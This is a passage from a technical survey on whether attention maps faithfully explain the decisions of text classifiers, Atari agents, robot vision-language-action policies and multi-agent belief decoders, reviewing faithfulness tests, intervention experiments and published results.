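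Serrano and Smith tested it by changing the encoder. One version used a recurrent encoder, which could carry information from any word to any other. A second used convolutions, so each vector drew on a word and at most two neighbours on either side. A third had no encoder, so each vector came from one word. Decisions changed after far fewer removals with the convolutions than with the recurrent encoder, and after fewer still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention generally ranked inputs at least as well as the gradient did, but the product of the two often ranked them better still.

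Less mixing made the models somewhat less accurate. For the models with a single attention layer over words, accuracy was:

| Encoder | Yahoo Answers | IMDb | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 75.5% | 49.1% | 56.6% | 62.3% |
| Convolutional | 73.1% | 48.2% | 54.4% | 60.7% |
| None | 72.3% | 45.4% | 50.2% | 58.2% |

Limiting each vector to its close neighbours cost between 0.9 and 2.4 points, which seems a fair price for a more readable map.

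### Weights without a sign

Attention weights are never negative, so they don't show whether an input counted for or against a decision. For example, a classifier that rates a restaurant review as negative may attend to both "good service" and "horrible food". The attention map highlights both phrases in the same way, even though the praise counted against the negative rating.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. They take the input $x^*$ with the largest score, ignoring its sign, remove it, and record the change in the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat y$:

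$$\Delta C=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x\setminus x^*)_{\hat y}.$$

If an input's score is positive, removing the input should lower the confidence, so that $\Delta C$ is positive. A rise in confidence counts as a violation. The results are averages over three ways of removing an input: cutting it out, setting its attention to zero, and replacing it with a blank.

Raw attention failed on 31 per cent of inputs to LSTMs, convolutional networks and similar models, compared with 43 per cent for a random explanation. For two transformers that answer questions about images, it failed on 45 per cent, barely better than the 47 per cent for a random explanation. In these transformers, the fact that an input had the most attention was therefore almost no help in judging whether it supported the answer.

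This objection doesn't apply to a viewer who reads brightness only as the amount of influence, in either direction. Raw attention did better on the group's other measures, most of which put little emphasis on the sign of the top input. But few heat maps come with a warning that the brightest spot may have pushed the model toward the opposite answer.

### A one-layer model worked out in full

These failures all come from experiments on particular models. Lopardo and colleagues instead derived what three kinds of explanation compute for a transformer simple enough to analyse, with one attention layer and $K$ heads. A special token added to the text supplies the query $q$ for classification. Each head averages the value vectors $v_t$ using the weights $\alpha_t$, and a linear layer $W_\ell$ turns the result into one number. The output $f$ is the mean of these numbers over all heads, and the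 model classifies the text as positive if $f$ is above zero.

The explanation based on attention takes either the mean or the maximum of each word's weights over the heads:

$$\alpha\text{-avg}_t=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha^{(i)}_t,\qquad \alpha\text{-max}_t=\max_i\alpha^{(i)}_t.$$

The gradient explanation starts from the derivative of the output with respect to the vector $e_t$ that represents the word and its position. For a single head this is

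$$\nabla_{e_t}f=\alpha_t\,W_v^{\top}W_\ell^{\top}+\frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_\ell\Big(v_t-\sum_s\alpha_s v_s\Big)W_k^{\top}q,$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ produce the values and keys and $d$ is the length of a key. The first term is the effect of changing the word's value while its weight stays fixed. The second is the effect of changing its key, which shifts attention towards or away from the word. Like the removal formula above, the second term multiplies the weight by the difference between the word's value and the average.

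LIME replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the outputs. For a long text with no repeated words, the coefficient it gives to word $j$ at position $t$ is approximately

$$\beta_j\approx\tfrac32\,W_\ell\big(\alpha_t v_t-\alpha_{h,t}v_{h,t}\big),$$

again for one head, where $h$ marks the placeholder in the same position. With several heads, both the gradient and the LIME coefficient are means over the heads.

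All three explanations contain $\alpha_t$, so they correlate to some extent. Only the gradient and LIME also contain the values and the final layer. If $W_\ell v_t=0$, the final layer discards the word's contribution and $\alpha_t$ drops out of the LIME coefficient, but the word may still be bright on the attention map. Averaging the attention maps of several heads can also mislead. Suppose two heads each give a word a weight of 0.8, and the final layer turns the word's value into $+5$ for one head and $-5$ for the other. The contributions cancel, but the averaged map still shows 0.8.

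Another weakness of LIME is that a different placeholder can give a different explanation of the same decision. The coefficient in the LIME formula compares the word with the placeholder, so it is close to zero whenever the placeholder would contribute about as much as the word did.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME offer more useful insights than attention alone. Their formulas show that attention leaves out part of this model's computation, but not that LIME is faithful. An explanation can include more of the model's parameters and still be wrong about a particular decision. The analysis also covers only a single layer with no further non-linear steps, and the researchers warn that approximation errors may build up in deeper networks.

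### Repaired attention scores

Each of the three problems has a proposed remedy. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector, a method that Liu and colleagues credit to Kobayashi and colleagues, accounts for large values. Attention rollout, which is meant to deal with mixing, combines the weights of successive layers to trace attention back to the input. Multiplying each weight by its gradient accounts for size and sign.

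Liu and colleagues tested all of these. The table gives the violation rate and the average drop in confidence after removing the highest-scoring 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of inputs in turn. A larger drop is better.

| Score | Violations, simpler models | Confidence drop, simpler models | Violations, transformers | Confidence drop, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5% | 0.060 | 46.8% | 0.028 |
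| Raw attention | 30.9% | 0.248 | 45.4% | 0.136 |
| Attention × length of value | 24.4% | 0.257 | 42.3% | 0.146 |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9% | 0.359 | 28.7% | 0.127 |
| Attention rollout | n/a | n/a | 43.4% | 0.073 |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | n/a | n/a | 21.2% | 0.318 |
| Input × gradient | 12.1% | 0.310 | 50.1% | 0.090 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5% | 0.370 | 41.9% | 0.120 |

The length of the value vector helped only a little, which makes sense because a length has no sign. Rollout did worse than raw attention on confidence. The gradient made the biggest difference, but in the transformers it had to cover all the layers. Using only the last layer gave no better confidence drop than raw attention.

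Both the sign and the size of the gradient contribute to the improvement. On Yelp reviews, raw attention had a violation rate of 31 per cent. Multiplying it by the full gradient reduced this to 2 per cent, while using only the gradient's sign gave 16 per cent and using only its size gave 15 per cent. Attention multiplied by the gradient's size can never be negative, so the improvement from size alone must come from picking a different input as the most important one.

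Chrysostomou and Aletras proposed another repair in 2021, which adds task-specific information to the attention scores of text classifiers. Liu and colleagues object that tests of this and similar repairs measured only how well the size of a score matches an input's importance, not whether the input counts for or against the model's prediction.

The remaining approach is to train the weights themselves. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, did this for a model that predicts how one person or thing in a sentence feels about another. In "I respect my collaborator", annotators mark "respect" as the reason for a positive label. The training objective adds a penalty for attention that differs from these marks:

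$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{clf}}+\lambda\,\text{KL}(A\,\|\,\hat A).$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{clf}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\hat A$ is the model's attention, and $A$ spreads its weight evenly over the marked words. Performance rose by 4 to 8 points across their tasks, and a small number of annotated sentences was enough for half the gain.

Training attention to match human marks makes the map more plausible by design, so faithfulness needs a separate test. Zhong and colleagues mask one word at a time to find the word whose removal lowers the model's confidence most, then count how many words a reader would have to check, in order of attention, before reaching it. This avoids the noise from unimportant words that affected Jain and Wallace's tests. They report that ordinary attention was not faithful, and that training made it faithful where the annotators' marks were concise.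 The test is necessary because a penalty on the attention weights alone cannot ensure that the rest of the network uses the marked words. Pruthi and colleagues used a similar penalty to move attention away from the words their models relied on.

### Why use attention at all?

In 2020, Bastings and Filippova asked why researchers worry about whether attention is faithful when there are already saliency methods designed to measure the importance of inputs. Lopardo and colleagues side with them and cite an experiment by Thorne and colleagues on an LSTM that judges whether one sentence follows from another. In that experiment, LIME gave more accurate explanations than attention did.

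The question is a good one, but it depends on the alternatives working. Neely and colleagues cite a study in which LIME and a related method tended to rank a word that contributed nothing as the most important. In another, gradient methods did no better than random rankings when the experimenters removed the top inputs and retrained the model. Liu and colleagues also found mixed results. In the simpler models, Integrated Gradients and attention times gradient did about equally well. In the transformers, attention times gradient over all layers did much better than both pure gradient methods, though these results come only from questions about images.

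The best-performing score is a post hoc explanation, because someone has to choose an output and compute gradients back from it. It therefore lacks the main practical advantage of an attention map, which the policy or classifier has already produced. Raw weights are still useful for the narrower purpose of showing how a layer weighted the vectors it averaged.

Even after more recent experiments, researchers still need to check whether the inputs with the most attention matter most. Dangal and Shakya's 2026 result on function words is consistent with the distinction between an attention weight and what it multiplies. In Beylier and colleagues' 2025 study of Atari agents, the choice of saliency method again changed which objects seemed important.

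## Do these objections apply to agents that act?

Most of these objections also apply to agents, though one is weaker and there is a new one. Researchers ran the tests in the last two sections on classifiers, which take in one text and output one label. An agent chooses thousands of actions, and each action changes what it sees next. This helps experimenters, who can change the environment and watch how the agent responds. It also makes an attention map harder to interpret, because an action may depend on something the agent saw long before the current frame.

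### What carries over from text classifiers

Mott and colleagues' agent gets all its information from the current frame through four weighted sums. They argue that because attention is built into the agent, we can be more confident than with other saliency methods that the attended regions cause its actions. But Jain and Wallace's classifiers had the same kind of bottleneck, and moving the attention weights to different words often left the prediction unchanged.

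The agent's position codes make this harder to do. Each value vector includes 64 numbers that encode the cell's position, so each answer contains 64 sums such as

$$a_{(u,v)}=\sum_{i,j}A_{i,j}\cos(\pi u i/h)\cos(\pi v j/w).$$

These sums are the slowly varying Fourier components of the attention map. If all the weight moves from the top of the screen to the bottom, a channel that follows $\cos(\pi i/h)$ changes from about 1 to about −1, even if the two places look identical. Two maps can therefore produce the same answer only if they share the same coarse layout. In the film review, the weight could move from "waste" to "was" because the final layer needed only evidence of a negative opinion, not its location.

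The agent might still take the same action after getting a different answer, since the later layers may not use most of the position numbers. One could test this by shuffling the trained agent's attention weights, as Jain and Wallace did with their classifiers, and counting how often the action changes. Mott and colleagues did not run this test.

Wiegreffe and Pinter ask whether a model needs attention at all, and that question is easier to answer for this agent. If every cell had equal weight, the 64 position numbers would be the same in every frame, so the agent would have little information about where anything was.

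The objections about size and sign apply unchanged to agents. A ghost that is bright on the attention map may have made a left turn more or less likely, and a dim cell with large values may have mattered more than the ghost.

### Routes around the map

The text classifiers had a recurrent network before the attention layer. The 2019 agent has recurrent networks both before and after its attention layer, so information can bypass the current attention map in more ways.

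Besides the answers, the decision LSTM receives the queries, the last action and the last reward, and the map shows none of these. The agent can tell from a reward that its shot has hit an enemy, even if it did not attend to that enemy. The last action helps the agent keep track of a sequence of moves and continue it without using the screen, which could work for some time in a game as predictable as Seaquest. The queries come from the agent's memory, so they contain no new information about the game, but they give that memory a second way to influence the next decision.

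The largest route is the LSTM's hidden state. Mott and colleagues trained the agent on sequences of 50 steps, so training could directly reinforce the use of information up to 50 steps old. Because the agent repeats each action for four game frames, 50 steps cover 200 frames, or a little over three seconds at the Atari's usual 60 frames per second. The LSTM can also keep information for longer. To explain a single move, a viewer might need 200 attention maps (four heads over 50 steps), and these would still not show which answers the LSTM had kept.

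This also limits what experimenters can learn by changing the attention weights. Setting the attention on a ghost to zero in the current frame does not remove the information about the ghost that the agent has stored from earlier frames.

### How much of the screen a cell covers

The recurrent layer before the attention mixes information between neighbouring cells, as the recurrent encoders did between words. In an image, the layer sizes determine how far this mixing can spread.

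The first convolution uses windows 8 pixels wide, spaced 4 pixels apart. The second combines four neighbouring outputs of the first in each direction, so it covers one window plus three more steps of 4 pixels:

$$8+3\times 4=20\text{ pixels}.$$

The second convolution moves two outputs at a time, which puts neighbouring cells 8 pixels apart. The convolutional LSTM then combines each cell with its immediate neighbours. This adds 8 pixels on each side, for a total of 36. If the layer uses the same 3-by-3 window on its own memory, as such layers normally do, each earlier step adds another 8 pixels on each side. For a frame $k$ steps ago, a cell can draw on a square of width

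$$w_k=20+16(k+1)=36+16k.$$

This is 52 pixels for the previous step and 164 for eight steps ago, which is more than the 160-pixel width of the screen. (The main text of the paper mentions three convolutional layers, but its table of sizes lists two, and two are enough to produce the stated 27-by-20 grid.)

Each cell on the map stands for a block of 8 by 8 pixels, but it can carry information about 1,296 pixels of the current frame, roughly 20 times the 64 in its block. A cell over an empty piece of corridor may be bright because of a ghost 15 pixels away. This might explain some of the misplaced bright spots that Pham and Cangelosi found in the published videos.

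The overlap also makes it hard to remove an object by removing its cell. Away from the edges of the screen, each pixel can affect 16 to 25 cells, so the remaining cells can still carry information about the object.

These widths are upper limits, because the trained layers may give little weight to the edges of their windows and the LSTM's gates may discard old information. An experimenter could measure the actual spread by changing pixels at increasing distances from a bright cell and recording how much the cell's value vector changes.

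### Testing claims by changing the game

Simulated environments let researchers test the conclusions people draw from a saliency map. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Nine of the claims came from attention maps, including five by Mott and colleagues about scanning, trip-wires and similar patterns. According to the survey, no experiment had tested any of the nine.

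Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims in a standard form: a certain thing on the screen is salient, so the agent has learned to represent something, which leads to a certain behaviour. They tested three such claims on Breakout and the maze game Amidar, using versions in which experimenters can set the position of every object. The game draws a normal frame after each change, whereas blurring or masking pixels can produce pictures that never occur in play, so the network's response to them may mean little. The agents were feedforward networks, and the researchers made three types of post hoc saliency map for each.

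In Breakout, a player can knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball behind it. The tunnel is often bright on saliency maps, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, a tunnel elsewhere should be about as bright. Atrey and colleagues found that the tunnel became less salient when they shifted the bricks to the left and more salient when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well did not restore the original pattern. The tunnel's brightness depended heavily on its location, which is evidence against a general ability to recognise tunnels. The agent may still aim at tunnels in the usual place, since the researchers measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

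In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, so perhaps the agent used it to track its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at similar intervals, fixed it for the whole game, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected the agent's rewards, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the changes in reward and in saliency was at most 0.29 for each of the three saliency methods. The maps correctly marked the score as important, but they did not show whether it was helping or misleading the agent.

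In Amidar, enemies near the player seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to notice and avoid them. With the main saliency method, the researchers found no consistent relation between distance and saliency in 1,000 frames of normal play. With perturbation maps, reported in the appendix, closer enemies were slightly more salient in normal play, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers intervened to move the enemies, the relation disappeared for four of them and was very weak for the fifth. The correlation in normal play was probably caused by something else that varied with distance.

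The method would also work for built-in attention. An experimenter could shift the tunnel and check whether the attention follows it. The numerical results do not carry over, because they describe different maps and agents. The problem with the Amidar score probably does carry over, because an attention weight shows only where information comes from. The information itself is in the value vector, so a map could be bright over the score whatever the digits were.

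The procedure must change for agents with memory. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would not work well on recurrent agents, which can memorise what happened earlier. If an experimenter changed the score every few steps, the 2019 agent would respond to the whole series of changes, and it would be hard to isolate the effect of any one change.

### Robot policies

Much of the recent work on attention in policies concerns *vision-language-action models*. These are large networks, usually transformers, that take camera images and a written instruction and output commands for a robot. Developers usually train them to imitate demonstrations rather than by trial and error, but the same questions apply to their attention maps. The models split each image into patches and represent each patch, word and action as a vector called a token. An action-to-image map shows how strongly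 the action tokens attend to each image patch.

Many papers use such maps only as illustrations. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning agents in simple games, treats the total attention on an input as a measure of its importance. *SLIM-0.5B* (2026), which studies a robot policy, more cautiously describes its heat maps as a qualitative diagnostic, not as evidence of causes.

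In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked the action tokens' attention to either the image or the text in all layers of two models, π0.5 and OpenVLA, and measured how often the robot completed its task. The tasks came from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tests, and each success rate is based on 200 attempts.

| Model and blocked attention | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
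|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, none | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| π0.5, actions to image | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5, actions to text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| OpenVLA, none | 58.0% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenVLA, actions to image | 1.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |
| OpenVLA, actions to text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

OpenVLA still completed 44 per cent of the Spatial tasks when its action tokens could not attend to the image. The text tokens had probably absorbed information from the image while the model processed its input, and the action tokens then got it from them. A map of OpenVLA's attention from action tokens to the image leaves out this indirect route. In π0.5, the direct route from image to action was essential, so such a map is more relevant there, but it still does not show that the brightest patches were the ones that mattered.

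Interventions can also be hard to interpret. When Shi and colleagues blocked attention between image and text while π0.5 processed its input, success on LIBERO-10 fell to zero. When they also blocked the action tokens' attention to the text, success rose to 71.5 per cent. Much of the original drop seems to have occurred because the first block produced abnormal text tokens that disrupted the actions, not because it withheld information the robot needed.

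*STAR* (2026) changed the hidden states of a robot policy and compared its attention maps with those from an ordinary run on the same input. The maps looked similar in the three late layers the paper shows, and the share of attention on the relevant object stayed close to its original value. The maps therefore gave little sign that the hidden states had changed.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Magnitude*, tested whether the brightest patches help by removing most of the 256 image tokens from CogACT, another robot policy. They kept either the 45 tokens with the most attention or 45 lower-ranked ones. When the robot had to move one object near another, it succeeded 80 per cent of the time with the top tokens and 73.75 per cent with the lower-ranked ones. In tasks with drawers, the lower-ranked tokens did better than the top ones, and their success rate of 77.31 per cent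 was 4.61 points higher than the full set's. The brightest patches may have influenced the actions in the drawer tasks, but for the worse. A viewer who took them for the evidence behind a successful action would have been mistaken.

Maps can be partly informative, however. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, compared attention in π0.5 with a score they computed by blurring random sets of patches. If $m_{k,i}$ is 1 when patch $i$ stays clear in trial $k$ and 0 when it is blurred, the patch's score is

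$$S_i=\frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-m_{k,i})\,\|\hat a_k-a^*\|^2,$$

where $a^*$ is the normal action, $\hat a_k$ is the action in trial $k$, $N$ is the number of trials and $p$ is the chance that a patch stays clear. Zhang and colleagues then altered irrelevant parts of the scene in 1,000 episodes and compared the change in each map with the change in the robot's action. For attention, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.64 for the three types of alteration, and for their own score it was between 0.64 and 0.78. The comparison favours their score, which they calculate from changes in the action. It also takes about five seconds per decision, compared with less than a tenth of a second for the policy itself.

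In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) give the clearest test of what a map means. They kept the scene the same and changed the instruction to name a different object within the robot's reach. In simulation, the four policies they tested went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials. In their one example of the attention, from π0.5, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but the attention from the word tokens for the target stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked that up.

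Under the original instruction, this map would have suggested that the robot had found the object it was asked for. Changing the instruction showed that the attention did not depend on which object was named. The attention still matched the robot's action in this example, but Jiang and colleagues stress that this does not establish that it caused the mistake. *OGAM* (2026) proposes monitoring robots by comparing attention on the named target with attention on other objects. Such a monitor might detect this kind of failure even if attention were only a symptom of it.

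### How to test one claim

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) gives a useful standard for policies that write out their reasoning before they act. If someone overwrites a driving policy's plan to stay in its lane with a plan to turn right, the policy should steer right. By the same standard, changing what an attention map supposedly shows should change the action.

Take the claim that the 2019 agent avoids a corridor in Ms. Pac-Man because its attention falls on a ghost there. An experimenter could test it as follows:

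1. **Make the claim precise.** Decide in advance which attention heads count, how bright a cell has to be, and which exit from the next junction counts as avoiding the ghost.
2. **Save the starting points.** Collect perhaps 100 moments shortly before a junction, and save the state of the game and both of the agent's recurrent memories. Start every run from one of these moments, so that earlier interventions cannot affect it.
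3. **Add the ghost.** Play the last few steps before the junction twice, once with a ghost in the corridor and once without, using the same recorded actions. Then let the agent choose an exit. If the ghost makes no difference, the claim is false.
4. **Swap the cells.** In the run with the ghost, replace the keys and values of the bright cells with those from the run without it. Do this only at the last step in some runs and at every step in others. In a further set of runs, replace all the other cells instead.
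5. **Add a control.** Replace an equally large block of cells in an irrelevant part of the screen, to check that the replacement itself does not disturb the agent.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses swaps of this kind to test rival hypotheses about how robot policies select a target. *See like a Robot* (2026) provides a good example of the control. Success was 51.5 per cent when masks covered irrelevant parts of a policy's input, and lower when masks of equal size covered the robot and the target object.

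For the ghost, the rival explanations predict different results:

| Why the agent avoids the corridor | Bright cells swapped at the last step | Bright cells swapped at every step | Other cells swapped at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information now in the bright cells | Enters | Enters | Avoids |
| Memory of cells that were bright earlier | Avoids | Enters | Avoids |
| Information in the darker cells | Avoids | Avoids | Enters |

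"Enters" means the agent uses the corridor about as often as it does without a ghost. Only the top row would support the claim as people usually understand it. The middle row would mean that the ghost mattered but the map at the junction did not show why. Intermediate results would suggest that information takes several routes, and the size of each effect would roughly indicate how much each route matters.

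The experimenter should record the action probabilities at the junction as well as the exit taken, because a swap may weaken a preference without reversing it. The test also needs several separately trained agents, because one training run can be unrepresentative, as Mott and colleagues' conflicting Seaquest scores suggest.

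## How can a policy report what it believes is around it?

An attention map shows which parts of the input a policy used, but not what its memory holds about places that are out of view. Some policies have an auxiliary head for this. In the common design, a recurrent network or a transformer summarises the past in a hidden state $h_t$. One head uses $h_t$ to choose the action, and the auxiliary head uses the same $h_t$ to output something readable, such as a map of where the target is. The simulator knows where everything is, so during training the designers can compare this output with the truth. They add the error to the ordinary training objective:

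$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}.$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{RL}}$ is the loss computed from the rewards, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term, which trains the readable output. Training on that term normally changes the memory too, which learns to keep whatever the readable output requires. Most designers add the head for this reason. Rewards are rare and late, but a map can be checked at every step, so they hope that training on it will improve the memory and lead to better play. The readable output is often a by-product, which helps explain why the experiments mostly measure scores.

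### Exact beliefs and decoded maps

In work on partial observability, a *belief* is the probability of every possible state, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, write it as $b(s)=p(s\mid\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the history of observations and actions. After an action $a$ and a new observation $o'$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief. With a finite number of states, it is

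$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o'\mid s')\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''}O(o'\mid s'')\sum_s T(s''\mid s,a)\,b(s)}.$$

$T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $O(o'\mid s')$ is the probability of observing $o'$ in $s'$. The numerator uses the old belief to compute how likely the action is to lead to $s'$, then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. The denominator makes the probabilities sum to one.

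The Tiger problem is a standard small example. A tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agent can open a door or pay a small cost to listen. In the version used by Nishimori, Koyamada and Ishii (2023), in *End-to-End Policy Gradient Method for POMDPs and Explainable Agents*, the sound comes from the wrong door 15 per cent of the time. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 for each door. If it hears the tiger on the left once, the belief in "left" rises to 0.85. After a second sound from the left it is

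$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2+0.15^2}\approx 0.97,$$

but a second sound from the right would return it to 0.5. An agent that knows its exact belief can forget the sounds themselves, because the belief contains everything in the history that matters for acting well.

Computing a belief this way requires the probabilities $T$ and $O$, and in a large world it takes too much computation. A decoded map is a learned estimate. Suppose $g$ is 1 if a certain cell contains the target and 0 if it does not, and the designers train the map by squared error. The best output for that cell is then

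$$\mathbb E[g\mid h_t]=P(g=1\mid h_t).$$

A decoder's best output is a probability given the hidden state, while the exact belief is a probability given the whole history. If the hidden state no longer records that the south was searched, even a perfect decoder will show the target as possibly there, although the history rules it out. A map also gives each cell's probability separately. If two teammates are certainly together, but in either the north room or the south room, the map shows both rooms as half-bright and cannot rule out one teammate in each. Real decoders only approximate the best output, and are probably least accurate in situations that were rare in training.

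When decoding works, the map can resemble an exact belief quite closely. In *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018) moved an agent at random around a square room, where it could see only a five-by-five patch. They decoded a map of where the agent might be and which way it might be facing. At first the map excluded only positions that did not fit the agent's past moves. When the top wall came into view at step 32, the map narrowed to three neighbouring possibilities, and after another 20 steps only one remained.

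A recurrent network trained only on rewards can learn to encode much of the belief in its hidden state. Lambrechts and colleagues trained such networks on a maze where the agent must go down a 50-cell corridor and then turn towards a treasure. Only the first observation shows which way to turn. They estimated the mutual information between the hidden state and the belief, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, close to the maximum of 6.67. But when they added variables unrelated to the reward, the hidden state's information about those variables fell during training.

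*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) also found selective, task-dependent maps in the memories of agents that could sense only their own motion. These agents reached about 95 per cent of their goals in new environments. Anyone who wants to see everything an agent has come across cannot rely on a reward-trained memory to keep it.

### BAMS: a map for each member of a team

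*Multi-agent Cooperative Games Using Belief Map Assisted Training* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) added a map decoder to agents that hunt as a team. Its Belief-map Assisted Multi-agent System (BAMS) plays a predator-prey game on a grid. In most experiments, the prey stays in one place and each agent sees only the nine cells centred on itself. An agent loses 0.05 points per step until it reaches the prey, and the game is complete when all agents have reached it.

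The agents share information by broadcasting their hidden states. At every step, agent $j$ chooses a gate $g_j$ of 1 or 0, and its message is $m_j=g_jh_j$, so a closed gate sends only zeros. At the next step, agent $i$ combines the messages by soft attention. Its own hidden state supplies the query, and each message supplies a key and a value:

$$q_i^t=W_qh_i^t,\qquad k_j^t=W_km_j^{t-1},\qquad v_j^t=W_vm_j^{t-1},$$

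$$\alpha_{ij}^t=\frac{\exp(q_i^t\cdot k_j^t/\sqrt d)}{\sum_l\exp(q_i^t\cdot k_l^t/\sqrt d)},\qquad c_i^t=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}^tv_j^t.$$

The matrices $W$ are learned, and $\sqrt d$ is a fixed scaling factor. An LSTM then uses the combined message $c_i^t$ and the agent's own encoded observation to update the agent's hidden state.

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ could be displayed as a list of the teammates whose messages the agent drew on. This list would be harder to interpret than a map over an image, because each message is a vector of 64 numbers that summarises the sender's whole history, including what the sender received from others. If the linear layers add no constants, a silent teammate has a logit of 0 and still gets a positive weight from the softmax. With one sender at a logit of 2 and two silent teammates, the sender gets 0.79 and each silent teammate gets 0.11. Luo and colleagues publish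 no attention weights from their games, so the map is the only part of the display that readers can examine.

The decoder expands the 64 numbers of a hidden state into a grid as large as the environment. In games with obstacles, each cell has four entries, which stand for whether an agent has explored it and whether it contains a predator, the prey or an obstacle. On a 12-by-12 grid this makes 576 entries. A central controller follows all the agents during training and draws the true map $G_i^t$ for comparison with the decoded map $b_i^t$:

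$$\mathcal L=\lambda_1\sum_t\text{MSE}(G_i^t,b_i^t)+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{RL}}.$$

MSE is the mean squared error over the entries. Gradients from both terms reach the LSTM and the attention layer, so the map error also trains the agents to send and select messages that help a teammate draw the map.

The table shows the average number of steps to complete the game, where fewer is better. The baselines are TarMAC, an earlier system with attention over messages, and IC3Net, which has gates but no attention.

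| Game | BAMS | BAMS without decoder | TarMAC | IC3Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, 3 agents | 8.17 | 12.39 | 8.79 | 12.48 |
| 12 × 12, 5 agents | 21.64 | 29.80 | 22.59 | 32.90 |
| 20 × 20, 10 agents | 56.46 | 71.76 | 60.72 | 73.82 |
| 12 × 12, 20 obstacles | 36.51 | 44.78 | n/a | 48.56 |

On the 12-by-12 grid with five agents, the decoder cut the number of steps by 27 per cent. BAMS led TarMAC by only 4 per cent, but its agents chose to transmit 27 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for TarMAC's. Luo and colleagues also found an error in TarMAC's code that can let a message through a closed gate.

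Without the decoder, agents transmitted only 4 per cent of the time in this game, so part of the gain may come from messages becoming worth sending. Results with different team sizes also suggest this. Luo and colleagues trained agents in teams of five and tested them in teams of two to fifteen. With the decoder, the average fell from 23.04 steps in the smallest team to 18.88 in the largest. Without it, the average rose from 28.53 to 34.82, which the researchers attribute to difficulty in finding the useful information among more messages. With fifteen agents, a simple hand-written rule still beat BAMS, needing 15.56 steps. Under this rule, agents sweep the grid row by row and broadcast the prey's location when they see it.

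### One illustrated game

Luo and colleagues show the decoded maps from two steps of one game with five agents on the 12-by-12 grid. At the first step, before any messages arrived, every agent's map placed the prey close to that agent. One agent, Gray, reached the prey on the second step, and Gray and another agent, Green, sent messages during the first two steps. By the third step, all five maps placed the prey in the area around its true location. They also marked the centre and right of the grid as explored, which matched the routes of Gray and Green.

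The researchers describe the first maps as optimistic, but if the game places the prey at random, the maps are wrong as beliefs. An agent that has seen nine empty cells should give each of the other 135 cells a probability of 1/135, whether near or far. Apparently, either the decoder had not learned this or the memory did not hold the necessary information.

The maps also faintly marked the left and bottom of the grid as explored, although Blue and Yellow, the agents there, had sent nothing. Luo and colleagues suggest that the agents have a kind of mutual understanding without communication. A simpler explanation is that teams usually spread out, so a decoder trained on thousands of true maps would learn that some agent has probably explored the far side by the third step. That belief would still be reasonable, but it would come from averages over past games and contain no information about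 what Blue and Yellow did in this one.

One game cannot show how common either pattern is. Luo and colleagues claim that the maps make the agents' decisions much easier to interpret, but they measure steps, communication and speed of learning. They do not report how often the maps were right or test whether they explain the agents' decisions.

### BEPAL: predicting what teammates will do

The BAMS decoder works only on grids. In a successor from the same research group, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, replaced the map with predictions about each teammate. The new system, BEPAL, has two auxiliary heads. A two-layer network predicts motion features, which in the predator-prey game include positions and directions of movement, along with the location of the prey. A single linear layer predicts the discounted reward that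 each teammate will collect. The auxiliary loss adds the errors over all agents and time steps:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}=\sum_t\sum_i\Big(\mu\,\text{MSE}(\bar b^t,b_i^t)+\nu\,\text{MSE}(\bar p^t,p_i^t)\Big).$$

Here $b_i^t$ and $p_i^t$ are agent $i$'s motion and reward predictions, the barred symbols are the true values, and $\mu$ and $\nu$ set the importance of each.

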